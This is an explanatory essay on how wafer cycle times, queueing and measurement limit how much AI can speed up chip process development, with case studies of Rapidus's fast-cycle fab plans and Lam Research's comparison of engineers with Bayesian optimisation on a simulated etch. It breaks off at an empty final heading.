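# How physical cycle times limit AI's speed-up of chip process development

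## How a chipmaking process is developed

Semiconductor process development is the search for a sequence of manufacturing steps that turns bare silicon wafers into working chips, reliably and at a price customers will pay. Chipmakers repeat this work for every node, or process generation, such as 7 nm or 2 nm (the number is a label and need not match the size of anything on the chip). It takes years, and much of that time is spent waiting for wafers to pass through the factory, for measurements, and for new machines and buildings. AI already helps engineers with some of the work between these waits, and forecasts of rapid AI-driven chip progress depend on how far that help can go. If AI supplied unlimited engineering skill, so that engineers had the right diagnosis and a well-chosen next experiment as soon as the data came in, how much of the development time would remain?

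### From one layer to a full flow

A chip is a stack of patterned layers that a factory, or fab, builds on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The transistors, the switches that do the computing, sit at the bottom, and layers of metal wiring above connect them. To make one layer, the fab first deposits a thin film across the wafer. It then coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate that carries the layer's design. A developing fluid washes away part of the resist and leaves the rest as a stencil. Plasma, an electrically charged gas, etches the film through the gaps in the stencil. The fab strips off the leftover resist, cleans the wafer, and measures whether the lines have the right width and line up with the layer underneath. Engineers call each layer made this way a mask layer. The wafer then goes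 through these steps again for the next layer, often on the same machines.

A modern process has between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, about a third each for patterning, deposition and etching, according to EE Journal's *Accelerating and Reducing the Cost of Semiconductor Process Development*. Intel's *Advancing Chipmaking, 4,000 Steps at a Time* (2021) gives roughly 4,000 for Intel's own processes, but the two sources probably count steps differently. The whole sequence of steps is called the process flow.

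Each step has its own recipe. A plasma step may use up to ten gases and several stages, each with its own temperature and pressure, and raising one setting can have opposite effects depending on the others. Steps also interact. For example, an etch that works on a test film may cut too deep if an earlier step leaves that film slightly thinner. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) found in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* that even well-established groups of steps, known as modules, often behave unexpectedly next to new ones. A fab manager told them, "Every new module will have at least one major problem to solve."

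### The stages of development

Development begins with research on materials and transistor shapes, much of it done outside the company that will use the results. Chip History's *Intel's R&D Pipeline* describes the system set up by Sunlin Chou, who ran Intel's technology development. Ideas moved from outside research to Intel's own laboratories, then through pathfinding and development into manufacturing, on a 24-month cycle.

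Pathfinding means choosing the modules for the new node, and this choice strongly affects how long the later stages take. A module that a fab already runs is the easiest to include. A new module on a familiar machine is harder, and a new module on a new machine is hardest, because engineers have to learn the chemistry and the equipment together. Appleyard and colleagues followed a memory maker, given the pseudonym Supreme Technologies, for which about 90% of the process steps were new, compared with a more typical 50–55%. The company planned to have a baseline process running in two years and needed about three. A second company in the study, called Multiplex Electronics, tried to keep at least 70% of steps and equipment the same from one generation to the next. Both cases are thirty years old and involve much simpler chips, but chipmakers still limit how much they change at once. TSMC, the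 largest contract chipmaker, reports in its account of 2025 that it built its A16 process on its 2 nm process and design rules, and added a new way of supplying power from the back of the wafer.

Engineers then test a candidate module in short-loop runs, which put a wafer through only the few steps under study. To test whether an etch cuts a clean trench, they need only the film, the printed pattern and the etch; the rest of the flow would add weeks and little information. Chipmakers first relied on short loops for the metal wiring. *Yield learning and process optimization on 65-nm CMOS technology* describes extending them to the trenches that isolate transistors from each other, the transistor gates and the contacts above them, and reports that the test chips quickly exposed both random and systematic defects.

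Short loops leave out the interactions that Appleyard and colleagues describe, so the modules must eventually be tested together in a full-flow run, which takes a wafer through every step to working chips. Engineers first set up a baseline, a complete reference version of the flow, and judge each change against it. Much of the information from a full-flow run comes late. Inspections along the way catch many errors, but the electrical test of special test patterns almost always comes just before the wafer leaves the fab, according to Leachman's (2014) notes for a manufacturing course. Some fabs also run the test earlier, though only some properties can be measured on a half-built chip.

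Customers need to start designing chips before the process flow is final. The chipmaker gives them a process design kit, which contains models of how the transistors behave and design rules, such as the narrowest line and smallest gap a layout may contain. These rules commit the chipmaker and limit what its process engineers can still change, because a new rule can force designers to redo finished work. At Multiplex, the circuit designers fixed the rules early and the process group had to meet them. Supreme was still debating the size of its memory cell when it began moving the process to its production fab.

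The fab then begins trial production, which the industry calls risk production, making customers' chips before it has finished proving the process. During the same period, the chipmaker stress-tests finished chips to show that they will last for their intended life, a step called reliability qualification. In the final stage, the ramp, factories raise output and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) to normal production levels. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five TSMC fabs are due to start ramping 2 nm this year.

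Chipmakers run these stages for several nodes at once, so the interval between launches is shorter than the time one node takes to develop. In 2025 TSMC was raising yield and testing reliability at 2 nm, preparing A16 for trial production, setting up a baseline for the later A14 node and exploring what comes after it. According to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*, engineers were already working on A14's baseline in 2024, and TSMC expects volume production in 2028. That is roughly four years from baseline work to volume production, not counting the earlier research and pathfinding. A14 should still follow 2 nm, which entered volume production in late 2025, by only two to three years.

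### The learning cycle

Most of the time between baseline and ramp is spent on learning cycles. In each cycle, engineers start a set of wafers, measure them, find the cause of a fault and choose the next change. A cycle consists of wafer time, while the wafers are in the fab; measurement time, while machines and technicians collect data from them; and thinking and decision time, while engineers interpret the data and managers agree on what to do.

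Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor Process Development* estimates that one development cycle took about three months for processes with fin-shaped transistors, the generation before today's 2 nm designs. Processing the wafers took about two months, and characterising the results, modifying the process and submitting new test wafers took about one. A fab needed 8 to 12 cycles to reach production, at $45–50 million each. The article promotes simulation software, so it may overstate how slow physical development is, but the proportions are useful for a first calculation.

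Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives the arithmetic for a project in which only some stages speed up. Let each stage take a share w of the original time and run s times faster than before, and let h stand for any extra work that the new method brings. The new total, as a fraction of the old, is

R = h + w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …

Wang applies this formula to chip design, using shares he invented for illustration, but the formula holds for any stages that follow one another. Wafer time takes up two-thirds of the three-month cycle and everything else takes one-third. If AI made everything else ten times faster at no extra cost, R would be 2/3 + 1/30, or 0.70, and the cycle would shrink to about two months and three days. Even if everything else took no time, the cycle would still take two months, so the overall speed-up could never exceed 1.5 times. The limit for faster thinking alone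 is lower, because the remaining month includes physical measurement as well as thought.

Wang also distinguishes the computing in chip manufacture from the handling of material. NVIDIA, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys reported that certain calculations for mask patterns now run roughly 40 to 60 times faster. These faster calculations do not speed up the movement of wafers through lithography machines.

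Still, the steps around wafer processing can become much slower. In *Faster learning cycles*, an essay from the analysis firm TechInsights, Hutcheson recalls chipmakers that centralised or outsourced their analytical work to save money. Answers that used to take half a day to a day then took one to two weeks, and engineers lost more time returning to problems they had set aside. He thinks this did much to push those companies out of leading-edge manufacturing, most of them by the 65 nm node. This is an experienced observer's judgement without a controlled comparison, but the mechanism is plausible because, as he notes, much of development has to be done one step after another.

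### Serial rounds and parallel trials

Serial rounds are learning cycles that must follow one another because each depends on the last one's result. Parallel trials are experiments run at the same time within one round. A fab can easily run many of them because wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, and engineers can give each wafer a different recipe at the step they are studying.

Suppose a team wants to etch a deep trench and tries 100 recipes at once, one per wafer, across four lots. The recipes combine different pressures and power levels. The results show which recipe is best, but even that one leaves a residue at the bottom of the trench. From the make-up of the residue, the team infers that adding a little oxygen might help. None of the 100 recipes contained oxygen, so the team needs a second round to test the idea. Running 1,000 combinations of pressure and power in the first round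 might have found a better pressure setting, but it would not have tested oxygen.

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out how to balance parallel and sequential testing when a designer has a fixed list of candidates and exactly one is right. Each test costs money and each round takes time. With 100 equally likely candidates, testing all of them together takes one round and 100 tests. Two batches of 50 take an average of 1.5 rounds and 75 tests, because half the time the right one is in the first batch. Testing one by one takes only about 50 tests on average, but also about 50 rounds, or more than twelve years at three months a round. In general, expensive tests favour going one at a time and slow tests favour large batches. As the list grows, the best number of rounds rises only with the square root of its length.

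Chip wafers are slow and expensive to process, so process engineers combine parallel and sequential testing. The model leaves out the oxygen problem because, in the model, the best candidate is on the list from the start and each test only eliminates candidates. But in process development a result often adds candidates, and engineers can't use extra parallel capacity to run tests that nobody has thought of yet.

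Greater skill might reduce the number of cycles. A sufficiently good engineer or AI system could have predicted the residue and put oxygen in the first batch. The whole project could therefore speed up by more than the 1.5-times limit on a single cycle. If each cycle ran 1.5 times faster and better predictions halved the number of cycles, the 24 to 36 months implied by Semiconductor Engineering's figures would fall to between 8 and 12, a threefold speed-up. The main dispute is over how many successive cycles skill can remove, which depends on how much engineers could work out from existing knowledge before any wafer comes back.

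SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's trade association, describes simulation software that runs the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days instead of months. But the models need real measurements to start from, and they must be tuned for each production line because no two are identical. Babak Taheri, then chief executive of Silvaco, which sells simulation software, conceded in an interview for *Applying AI in Fab Technology Co-Optimization* (Smith, 2023) that AI can reduce the number of silicon experiments but "cannot eliminate the need" for them.

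### Three tests for a wait

The waits here and in every later case fall into three groups, depending on whether physics, queues and money, or human work sets their length.

Physics sets the minimum time for a step when the wafer, machine or material needs that long even without other delays. For example, a film grows at a certain rate, and a chip must spend a certain time under stress before it shows wear. This minimum applies to a particular method, so an engineer may still lower it by finding a faster chemistry.

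Some delays in process development come from queues and limited budgets, and the work could start at once if someone paid for more capacity or gave the job priority. Wafers in a fab spend most of their time waiting, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. Supreme's small development fab had only one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to queue for them. At a comparable stage, Multiplex's development fab was processing up to seven times as many wafers a week. AI can schedule a queue better, but Wang says a 5% gain in throughput on one set of machines may do nothing for a chip's delivery date if the bottleneck is elsewhere.

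At some steps, the wait depends on how quickly people can take measurements, diagnose faults, pass on information or make decisions. Process engineers can spend up to 20% of their time measuring microscope images by hand, according to figures that EE Journal took from a company selling software to automate this. Semiconductor Engineering's *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning* describes fault investigations that pass between several teams, which often transfer the data manually. Appleyard and colleagues cite statistical work by Hatch and Mowery in which fabs that assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving cut their defects faster, though moving those engineers affected other processes in the same fab. Slow decisions can also take engineers away from this work. While Supreme put off choosing its memory cell, its engineers left problems in the process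 flow to study the technical trade-offs of each candidate, with little input from the marketing staff who would normally share in the choice.

Supreme had to send its finished chips abroad for packaging before it could run reliability tests on them. This step was slow because of the distance, because the packaging plant gave the tiny test lots low priority, and because the development fab sometimes shipped them late.

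## Moving a wafer through the fab: Rapidus's 50-day target

In the previous section's three-month learning cycle, the wafers spent two months in the fab, and faster diagnosis did not shorten that time. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company that started in 2022 and wants to make 2 nm chips for other firms, has built its business plan around shortening it. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, its chief executive compared two kinds of production line (Koike 2025, *Up and Running with Rapidus*). A conventional line takes 120 days to finish an ordinary lot and 50 days to finish a "super hot" lot, which gets priority at every machine. A line that processes wafers one at a time at every step would take 50 days for an ordinary lot and 15 days for a super hot one.

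Koike's chart labels this a "concept" and credits the numbers to in-house research, so they are targets. The 120-day starting point is plausible, however, because a 2021 Semiconductor Industry Association estimate, quoted by EmbeddedRelated, is 14 to 20 weeks (98 to 140 days) for advanced processes. According to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025), Rapidus hopes that customers will accept chips a little behind the best available in return for getting them sooner.

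### What fills the time

Cycle time is the calendar time from a wafer's start to its finish in the factory. Some of it is processing, when a machine heats, coats, exposes or etches the wafer. The wafer spends the rest waiting for a machine or for the other wafers in its lot, travelling between machines, and sitting idle while engineers check a suspicious measurement. Most of the total is waiting, as the previous section noted.

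A simple rule called Little's law connects cycle time to the number of lots in the factory:

cycle time = lots in process ÷ lots finished per month

A fab with 12,000 lots in process that finishes 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. The rule describes averages in a fab that starts and finishes wafers at the same rate. If the fab starts more than it finishes, lots pile up and cycle time keeps growing.

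According to Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025), Rapidus plans to reach 25,000 wafers a month, or 1,000 lots of 25. At that output, it would have about 4,000 lots in the fab at any moment if each lot took 120 days, and about 1,700 if each took 50. To meet its 50-day target, Rapidus must therefore remove more than half of the lots, and most of the lots it removes would otherwise be waiting in queues.

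### Days per mask layer

Fabs compare their speed by dividing the cycle time by the number of mask layers, because each layer repeats roughly the same steps. Robert Leachman, a professor of industrial engineering at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering in 2017 that a typical fab took 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer and the best took 0.8. EmbeddedRelated suggests 1 to 2 days as a working range, but cites a 2010 survey that put the average at 2.5 days for 300 mm wafers, the size leading-edge fabs use.

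The number of mask layers has grown with each node. A 28 nm chip has 40 to 50 layers and a 14 nm or 10 nm chip about 60. In 2017 the industry expected 80 to 85 at 7 nm and about 100 at 5 nm. At roughly a day per layer, that meant a cycle time of about 40 days at 28 nm, 60 at 14 nm and 100 at 5 nm. The machines became faster over this period, but Leachman said that process complexity had grown faster than the machines had improved.

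Much of this growth came from repeated patterning. Older lithography machines use 193 nm light, which can't print the finest patterns in one exposure. Engineers therefore split a pattern across two or three masks and repeat the printing and etching for each, or they print a coarse pattern once and use extra deposition and etching to multiply its lines. David Fried, then at the simulation company Coventor, told Semiconductor Engineering that quadrupling the lines and then cutting them with three more patterns could take 60 operations. Printing a simple layer takes about ten. Intel's 10 nm process, which a later section covers, depended heavily on these methods.

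An EUV scanner uses light with a much shorter wavelength and can often print the same pattern in one exposure, which removes the extra masks and the deposition, etching and cleaning steps around them. Michael Lercel of ASML, which makes EUV scanners, estimated in 2017 that EUV would cut at least a month from the cycle time at 7 nm. ASML had a commercial interest in a high estimate, but the mechanism is sound, and chipmakers have since moved many more layers to EUV. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), a talk by a Rapidus executive, includes a chart showing 6.5 times as many EUV masks at 3 nm as at 7 nm.

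EUV shortens the process flow, so even a lot that never waits in a queue finishes sooner. But EUV took decades to develop, and better scheduling or faster diagnosis would not have produced the same time saving.

### Why wafers wait

Queues form because lots arrive irregularly and machines stop without warning. If a machine is nearly always busy, it has little spare time to catch up after a breakdown, so the queue lasts. A standard approximation from queueing theory, known as Kingman's formula, gives the average wait at a single machine:

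wait ≈ V × u/(1−u) × process time

Here u is utilisation, the fraction of time the machine is busy, and V measures how irregular the arrivals and process times are. V is 0 if both are perfectly regular, and 1 if wafer lots arrive at random and process times vary about as widely as the gaps between arrivals.

If V = 1, a lot waits u/(1−u) times as long as the machine takes to process it. At 95% utilisation, the wait is 0.95/0.05, or 19 process times. At 80%, it is 0.80/0.20, or 4. Lowering utilisation from 95% to 80% therefore cuts the lot's total time at the machine, including processing, from 20 process times to 5, while reducing the machine's output by only 16%.

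Waits in large fabs are much shorter than the single-machine formula suggests, because a lot can go to whichever of several identical machines comes free first. With ten interchangeable machines, the usual extension of the formula gives waits of about 1.7 process times at 95% utilisation and 0.2 at 80%. A development line with only one machine of each kind, like the one at Supreme Technologies in the previous section, is much closer to the single-machine case.

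AI can lower V by predicting breakdowns or releasing lots at a steadier rate, and Koike's slides include an AI system to manage the factory. Halving V halves the wait, but for a single machine at 95% utilisation to match the wait at 80%, V would have to fall from 1 to about 0.21. That is a lot to expect of scheduling software, and a fab can get the same result by buying more machines.

### Batch furnaces and single-wafer machines

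Some of the irregularity comes from how fabs use furnaces. Many film depositions and heat treatments are slow, so fabs process wafers in large batches. The furnaces that Hitachi describes in *Vertical Furnaces for Thin Film Deposition and Annealing* (2011) each hold more than 100 wafers, or at least four lots.

Suppose a furnace run takes five hours and the furnace waits until four lots need the same recipe. If a lot arrives every two hours, the first one waits six hours for the run to start. After the run, all four lots reach the next machine together. If that machine needs 45 minutes per lot, the last one waits two and a quarter hours. The furnace has turned a steady flow into a burst, which raises V at the machines that follow.

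A single-wafer machine heats or coats one wafer at a time. If it takes five minutes per wafer, it finishes a lot of 25 in about two hours, without waiting for other lots. But it processes only 12 wafers an hour, while the furnace averages 20, so a fab would need five of these machines to replace three furnaces. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* lists the drawbacks: lower output from some machines, more complex equipment, and more work to coordinate wafer movement. It also warns that cycle times could get longer, which would happen if a fab bought too few single-wafer machines and ran them close to full capacity.

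Single-wafer machines also let engineers run more trials in parallel when developing a process, because each wafer can get its own recipe. In the previous section's example, engineers tried 100 etch recipes at once, one per wafer. A batch furnace gives every wafer in a run the same temperature and gas, so testing five temperatures takes five runs, or 25 hours at five hours each. A single-wafer machine could test them in 25 minutes.

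The idea predates Rapidus. *A new fab concept in the 300 mm wafer era* (Koike, 2000) proposed minimising cycle time by using single-wafer machines throughout. Koike was then running Trecenti Technologies, a joint venture between Hitachi and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. Ishimaru's talk reproduces a simulation from the paper, which appears to show cycle time falling by 40% for 25-wafer lots and 60% for 13-wafer lots. Rapidus's promised reduction from 120 days to 50 is 58%, close to the result for the smaller lots.

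Smaller lots save time because each wafer waits less for the others in its lot, but they nearly double the number of trips between machines. In a conventional fab, overhead vehicles carry the lots in sealed boxes along rails that can run for ten kilometres. Rapidus plans to use a grid system modelled on automated warehouses, so that a box does not have to wait behind others on the same track.

The time Rapidus would save also depends on the starting point. In a conference abstract, Ishimaru wrote that a wafer now takes "nearly six months" to manufacture, about two months longer than the figure Koike used in 2025. The 50-day target would be a 58% reduction from Koike's figure and about 70% from Ishimaru's.

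### Priority lots

By Koike's figures, a hot lot on the conventional line takes 50 days instead of 120, with no new equipment. The target for an ordinary lot on the new line is also 50 days. This raises the question of why a fab doesn't run every lot as a hot lot.

The reason is that priority only changes the order of the queue. When a hot lot arrives, the machine finishes the lot it is working on and takes the hot one next, so every lot that was ahead of it waits longer. Queueing theory has a version of the formula for this case. Let h be the share of the machine's time that hot lots use, and keep V = 1. A hot lot then waits u/(1−h) process times, and an ordinary lot waits u/((1−u)(1−h)). The waits for a single machine at 95% utilisation are as follows, in process times:

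| Machine time used by hot lots | Hot lot's wait | Ordinary lot's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 24 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 38 |
| 95% (all lots hot) | 19 | none left |

The average wait across all lots is 19 process times in every row. When hot lots are rare, each waits 18 fewer process times, and ordinary lots wait only slightly longer. When half the lots are hot, ordinary lots wait twice as long as they would with no hot lots. When every lot is hot, the wait is the same as when none are.

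The fastest lots cause longer delays than this, because the fab may hold a machine empty so that it is free when the lot arrives. Suppose the machine stands idle for one process time before each such lot. If the fab does this for one lot in a hundred, the machine's effective utilisation rises from 95% to about 96%, and the average wait at the machine rises from 19 process times to about 24. If it does this for one lot in twenty, effective utilisation reaches 99.75% and the average wait rises to about 400 process times. A busy fab can therefore run only a few such lots at once. Jacobs (2026), in *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans*, describes Rapidus's fast service as an express lane for customers who pay more, and considers it an open question whether this will make economic sense at large volumes.

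### How fast could one wafer go?

The 15-day figure is the strongest part of Rapidus's claim, because a wafer lot that hardly waits should take little more than its raw process time. Queue management cannot get a lot through the fab in less than that time.

A rough estimate can start from the 1,000 to 2,000 steps in a modern process. Leachman said that although the scanner spends only a minute on each wafer, it can take 45 minutes from the time a lot starts until the robot can take it away. The 25 wafers account for 25 of those minutes. The other 20 go to loading the lot and to steps such as coating and baking the resist, which every wafer passes through. If every step in the flow took about as long as this one, a lot of 25 would need 45 minutes per step, a lot of 13 would need 33, and a single wafer travelling alone would need 21. The raw process times in days would be:

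| Wafers in the lot | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31 | 47 | 63 |
| 13 | 23 | 34 | 46 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 | 29 |

Many steps are faster than lithography and some are much slower, so the table is only a rough guide. It also leaves out travel between machines, which would add about three and a half days at five minutes a trip over 1,000 steps. On these assumptions, a wafer could finish in 15 days only if it travelled almost alone through a flow at the short end of the range. Koike's chart doesn't give the lot size.

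Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* reported that Trecenti's fab normally took 1.0 day per mask layer and that its record was a 25-layer chip in 5.8 days, or 0.23 days per layer. Koike's slides don't give a layer count for the 2 nm process, but if it has 80 layers, it would take about 19 days at the record pace. To finish in 15 days, Rapidus would have to cut the time per layer to about a fifth below Trecenti's record, on a far more complicated chip.

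A third estimate is less reliable but gives a similar answer. A reader experienced in calculating fab cycle times commented on Semiconductor Engineering's article that good fabs often aim for two to three times the theoretical minimum. If the best fabs took 0.8 days per layer, the minimum would be about 0.27 to 0.4 days per layer, or 21 to 32 days for 80 layers. Together, the three estimates suggest a raw process time of roughly two to five weeks for a small or ordinary lot, so 15 days is at the bottom of the range.

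Chemistry and heat determine how long some of these steps take. When a furnace grows oxide on silicon, oxygen has to pass through the existing oxide, so growth slows as the film thickens. Atomic layer deposition, which coats the narrow spaces inside modern transistors, builds a film by exposing the wafer to one gas, clearing the chamber and exposing it to another. Each round adds roughly a tenth of a nanometre, so a 5 nm film takes about 50 rounds. At ten seconds a round, that takes more than eight minutes, however well the fab schedules the machine. Crystal growth, resist baking, wet cleaning and heat treatments that repair damaged silicon also have minimum times.

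Engineers can often speed up a reaction by raising the temperature, but heat also spreads the atoms added to the silicon to control its conductivity, and copper wiring tolerates much less heat than bare silicon. They have also shortened some heat treatments to seconds by replacing the furnace with lamps that heat one wafer at a time. AI might help find faster chemistries, though engineers would have to test each one on wafers before relying on it. Machine makers have already combined deposition and etching in one sealed machine, which saves a trip and a queue without changing the chemistry.

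### What speed costs, and who can pay

A fab can almost eliminate queues by leaving its machines idle more often. Lercel said that a fab with very low utilisation can run at its raw process time. But a fab needs about 19% more machines to make the same number of wafers at 80% utilisation as at 95%. Semiconductor Engineering cites a Berkeley estimate that a fab starting 50,000 wafers a month needs about 50 lithography machines, 40 etchers and 30 deposition machines. Dropping from 95% to 80% utilisation would take about nine more lithography machines, eight more etchers and six more deposition machines. In a leading-edge fab, some of the added lithography machines would be expensive EUV scanners.

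Most production fabs won't leave machines idle to move wafers faster, because they earn money from the number of wafers they sell. A development line exists to produce information and earns nothing directly from its wafers, so idle machines matter less if they bring results sooner. At the previous section's estimate of $45–50 million per learning cycle, a team with longer cycles also spends a lot of money on waiting. But if a development line has only one machine of an expensive type, a breakdown stops everything behind it.

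Development teams often run their test wafers as hot lots already, so they wait 50 days rather than the full 120. For them, that wait would fall to 15 days. If measurement, diagnosis and new instructions still take the month that the earlier estimate allowed, a learning cycle would fall from 80 days to 45, making it 1.8 times faster.

Shorter wafer times also make it more valuable for AI to speed up the rest of the cycle. If AI cut the remaining month to three days, a cycle with a 50-day wafer time would take 53 days instead of 80, which is only 1.5 times faster. With a 15-day wafer time it would take 18 days, or 4.4 times faster than the original 80. Twelve consecutive cycles would then take about seven months instead of more than two and a half years. This assumes that Rapidus meets its target and that engineers can measure the wafers in that time. Measurement is often slow, for reasons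 explained in the section on finding buried defects.

Some cycles also need new masks. In an eBeam Initiative survey reported by Semiconductor Engineering, the average time to make and ship a mask was 7.3 days for 28 nm, 12.8 days for 16 and 20 nm, and 8.7 days for 14 nm, and was expected to be 9.5 days for 10 and 7 nm. Much of that time goes to drawing the pattern with an electron beam. A newer machine with 262,144 beams could write a mask in 10 hours instead of 30. Changing a recipe usually requires no new mask, and a mask for a late layer can be made while the wafers are still going through the early ones. But if engineers change the first layer, the wafers have to wait for the mask, and a 9.5-day wait would lengthen an 18-day cycle by about half.

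### What Rapidus has shown

Rapidus received its first EUV scanner in December 2024 and started its first lot on 16 June 2025. Wafer processing took 12 days, 18 hours and 44 minutes, according to Koike's slides, and on 10 July the company had electrical measurements from working 2 nm transistors. This is quick for a new factory, but the lot probably went through only part of the full process. The slides don't include the number of layers, and a transistor test needs far less wiring than a finished chip. An 80-layer lot would have averaged 0.16 days per layer, much faster than Trecenti's record.

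Rapidus (2025) announced the result that month as the start of prototyping. According to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025), Koike did not disclose how many functional chips Rapidus had made. A year later, James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, reported that the company had about 60 potential customers but no firm commitment for large volumes. *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, an analysis by the research firm Futurum Group, describes the goals as company targets not yet backed by test data.

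The next milestone was working SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. SRAM is a much harder test than single transistors because a chip contains millions of SRAM cells, and small differences between the transistors in a cell can stop it from working. In November 2026, Shilov (2026) reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that Rapidus was struggling to make working cells. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme bei der SRAM-Fertigung* attributes the news to the Japan Times, which cited people familiar with the development. They said Rapidus had not yet made any working SRAM, although it had planned to by the summer. The company was reportedly also struggling with dust and other particles in its cleanrooms. Rapidus would not discuss the technical details and kept its target of starting mass production by March 2028.

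In December, CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips* reported that Rapidus still plans to make some chips in the year ending March 2028 but has delayed others until the following year or later. A spokesperson said advances in AI had led potential customers to ask for more demanding specifications.

About 500 days passed between the first transistor measurements and the SRAM report, enough time for ten trips through the fab at 50 days each, or more than thirty at 15 days. If the report is accurate, either Rapidus's wafers were moving more slowly than it had targeted, or many rounds of experiments had not been enough to find and fix the faults. Rapidus has not published the cycle times needed to tell which.

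## Choosing an etch recipe: Lam Research's contest between engineers and algorithms

Much of process development happens at a single machine. To develop a new etch, engineers do a short-loop run, cut the wafer open, examine it under an electron microscope and change the recipe. Each round takes hours or days, so the months that a wafer normally spends in the fab hardly matter. The number of experiments matters much more, and AI could reduce that number by choosing better experiments.

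Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines, turned recipe development into a game to compare engineers with computer algorithms. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) reports what each spent to develop the same etch. The study is more than three years old, and its algorithms had none of the general knowledge of today's language models, but it is still the best-documented comparison of engineers and algorithms on a chipmaking task.

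### A simulated etch with 11 settings

The players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. The opening in the mask was 200 nm wide, and a hole less than 2,000 nm deep counted as a failure. Radio-frequency power turned a mixture of gases into plasma. The fluorocarbon gases reacted with the silicon dioxide to form gases that left the hole, and they also laid down a Teflon-like coating that protected the mask and the walls. Oxygen thins this coating. Too much coating blocks the hole, while too little lets the walls bulge and the mask wear away.

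Players controlled these effects through 11 settings, including pressure, power, wafer temperature and gas flows. For each recipe, they received a cross-section image of the hole and six measurements, such as its width at the top and how much it narrowed towards the bottom. They finished when all six measurements were on target.

Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch cost another $1,000 for running the machine. Lam's team based these prices on actual costs. Of the 35,000 random recipes the team tried beforehand, only about one met the target.

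The game ran each recipe through a modified version of Coventor's commercial simulator, SEMulator3D, which returned a result in less than ten minutes. Real wafers would have cost too much, and differences between wafers, machines and measurements would have made the comparison less clear.

### The engineers' benchmark

Six process engineers with doctorates played, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They submitted an average of four recipes at a time and changed only one or two settings in 95% of their choices, so that they could tell what had caused any difference. Three people with no process experience also played for reference.

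The engineers progressed quickly at first, in a stage called rough tuning, then slowed during fine-tuning, when they struggled to get all six measurements right at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, which became the benchmark for the algorithms. A batch of four recipes costs $5,000, so $105,000 would pay for 21 batches, or 84 recipes.

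### How Bayesian optimisation works

The algorithms all used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each test is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results of a few initial tests. The model predicts the result of every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule called an acquisition function then picks the next recipe, the player tests it, and the algorithm refits the model with the new result. This repeats until a recipe meets the target or the money runs out.

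In Lam's game the algorithms tried to minimise a single number, the distance between a recipe's measurements and the target. Suppose the model starts by assuming that a typical recipe misses by m = 10 units, with an uncertainty of s = 4, and that the first recipe tested misses by y = 4. The most common type of model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar settings give similar results. Let ρ be the correlation it assumes between the tested recipe and another one, close to 1 if their settings are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are very different. Ignoring measurement error, the predicted miss μ and its uncertainty σ for the other recipe are

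μ = m + ρ(y − m)

σ = s√(1 − ρ²)

For a similar recipe with ρ = 0.9, the model predicts a miss of 4.6 with an uncertainty of 1.7. For a very different recipe with ρ = 0.1, it predicts 9.4 with an uncertainty of 4.0. With more results, the calculation uses matrices but works the same way.

The acquisition function has to balance recipes that the model predicts will do well against recipes whose results it predicts with little certainty. One common rule, the lower confidence bound, picks the recipe with the lowest μ − κσ, where κ sets how much the uncertainty σ counts. If κ = 1, the similar recipe scores 2.9 and the different one 5.4, so the algorithm picks the similar recipe and stays close to what already works. If κ = 3, they score −0.6 and −2.5, so it explores by picking the different one.

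Lam's team used three versions of the algorithm, with different models and rules. None started with any information about plasma or used the pictures. Each began with 32 random recipes, then tested one recipe per batch. Because the results depend partly on chance, the team ran each version 100 times and stopped a run once it had spent as much as the expert.

Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert, and the best version succeeded 11% of the time. The team let one run continue past the limit, and it reached the target after spending $739,000, equivalent to 353 recipes beyond the first 32. The algorithms did badly because they started with so little data, while the engineers knew roughly where to look before their first test. Even if each of the 11 settings could only be high or low, there would be 2,048 combinations, and 32 random recipes would cover less than 2% of them.

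### Engineer first, algorithm last

The team then had the expert start the search and an algorithm finish it. At one of five handover points, labelled A to E, the algorithm received all of the expert's results so far and a narrower range for each setting. It chose every remaining recipe without further help.

At A, the earliest point, the algorithms still lost to the expert more often than they won. At C, the best version of the algorithm, which used a Gaussian process and the lower confidence bound, reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000, including the expert's share. According to *Chips Making Chips* (Fried, 2023), a talk by a co-author of the study who was then a vice president at Lam, it beat the expert's $105,000 in 99% of its runs. The total cost rose again after C because the expert was by then fine-tuning and choosing worse recipes than the algorithm would have.

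The saving depended on which engineer and which algorithm were paired. Nobody yet knows how to find the best handover point in advance. The team found it by replaying the same simulated project hundreds of times, which no fab could do with real wafers. The team also expected engineers to have trouble trusting the algorithms, which changed many settings at once without explanation and often tried recipes that looked like a waste of money.

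### Half the cost, but how much time?

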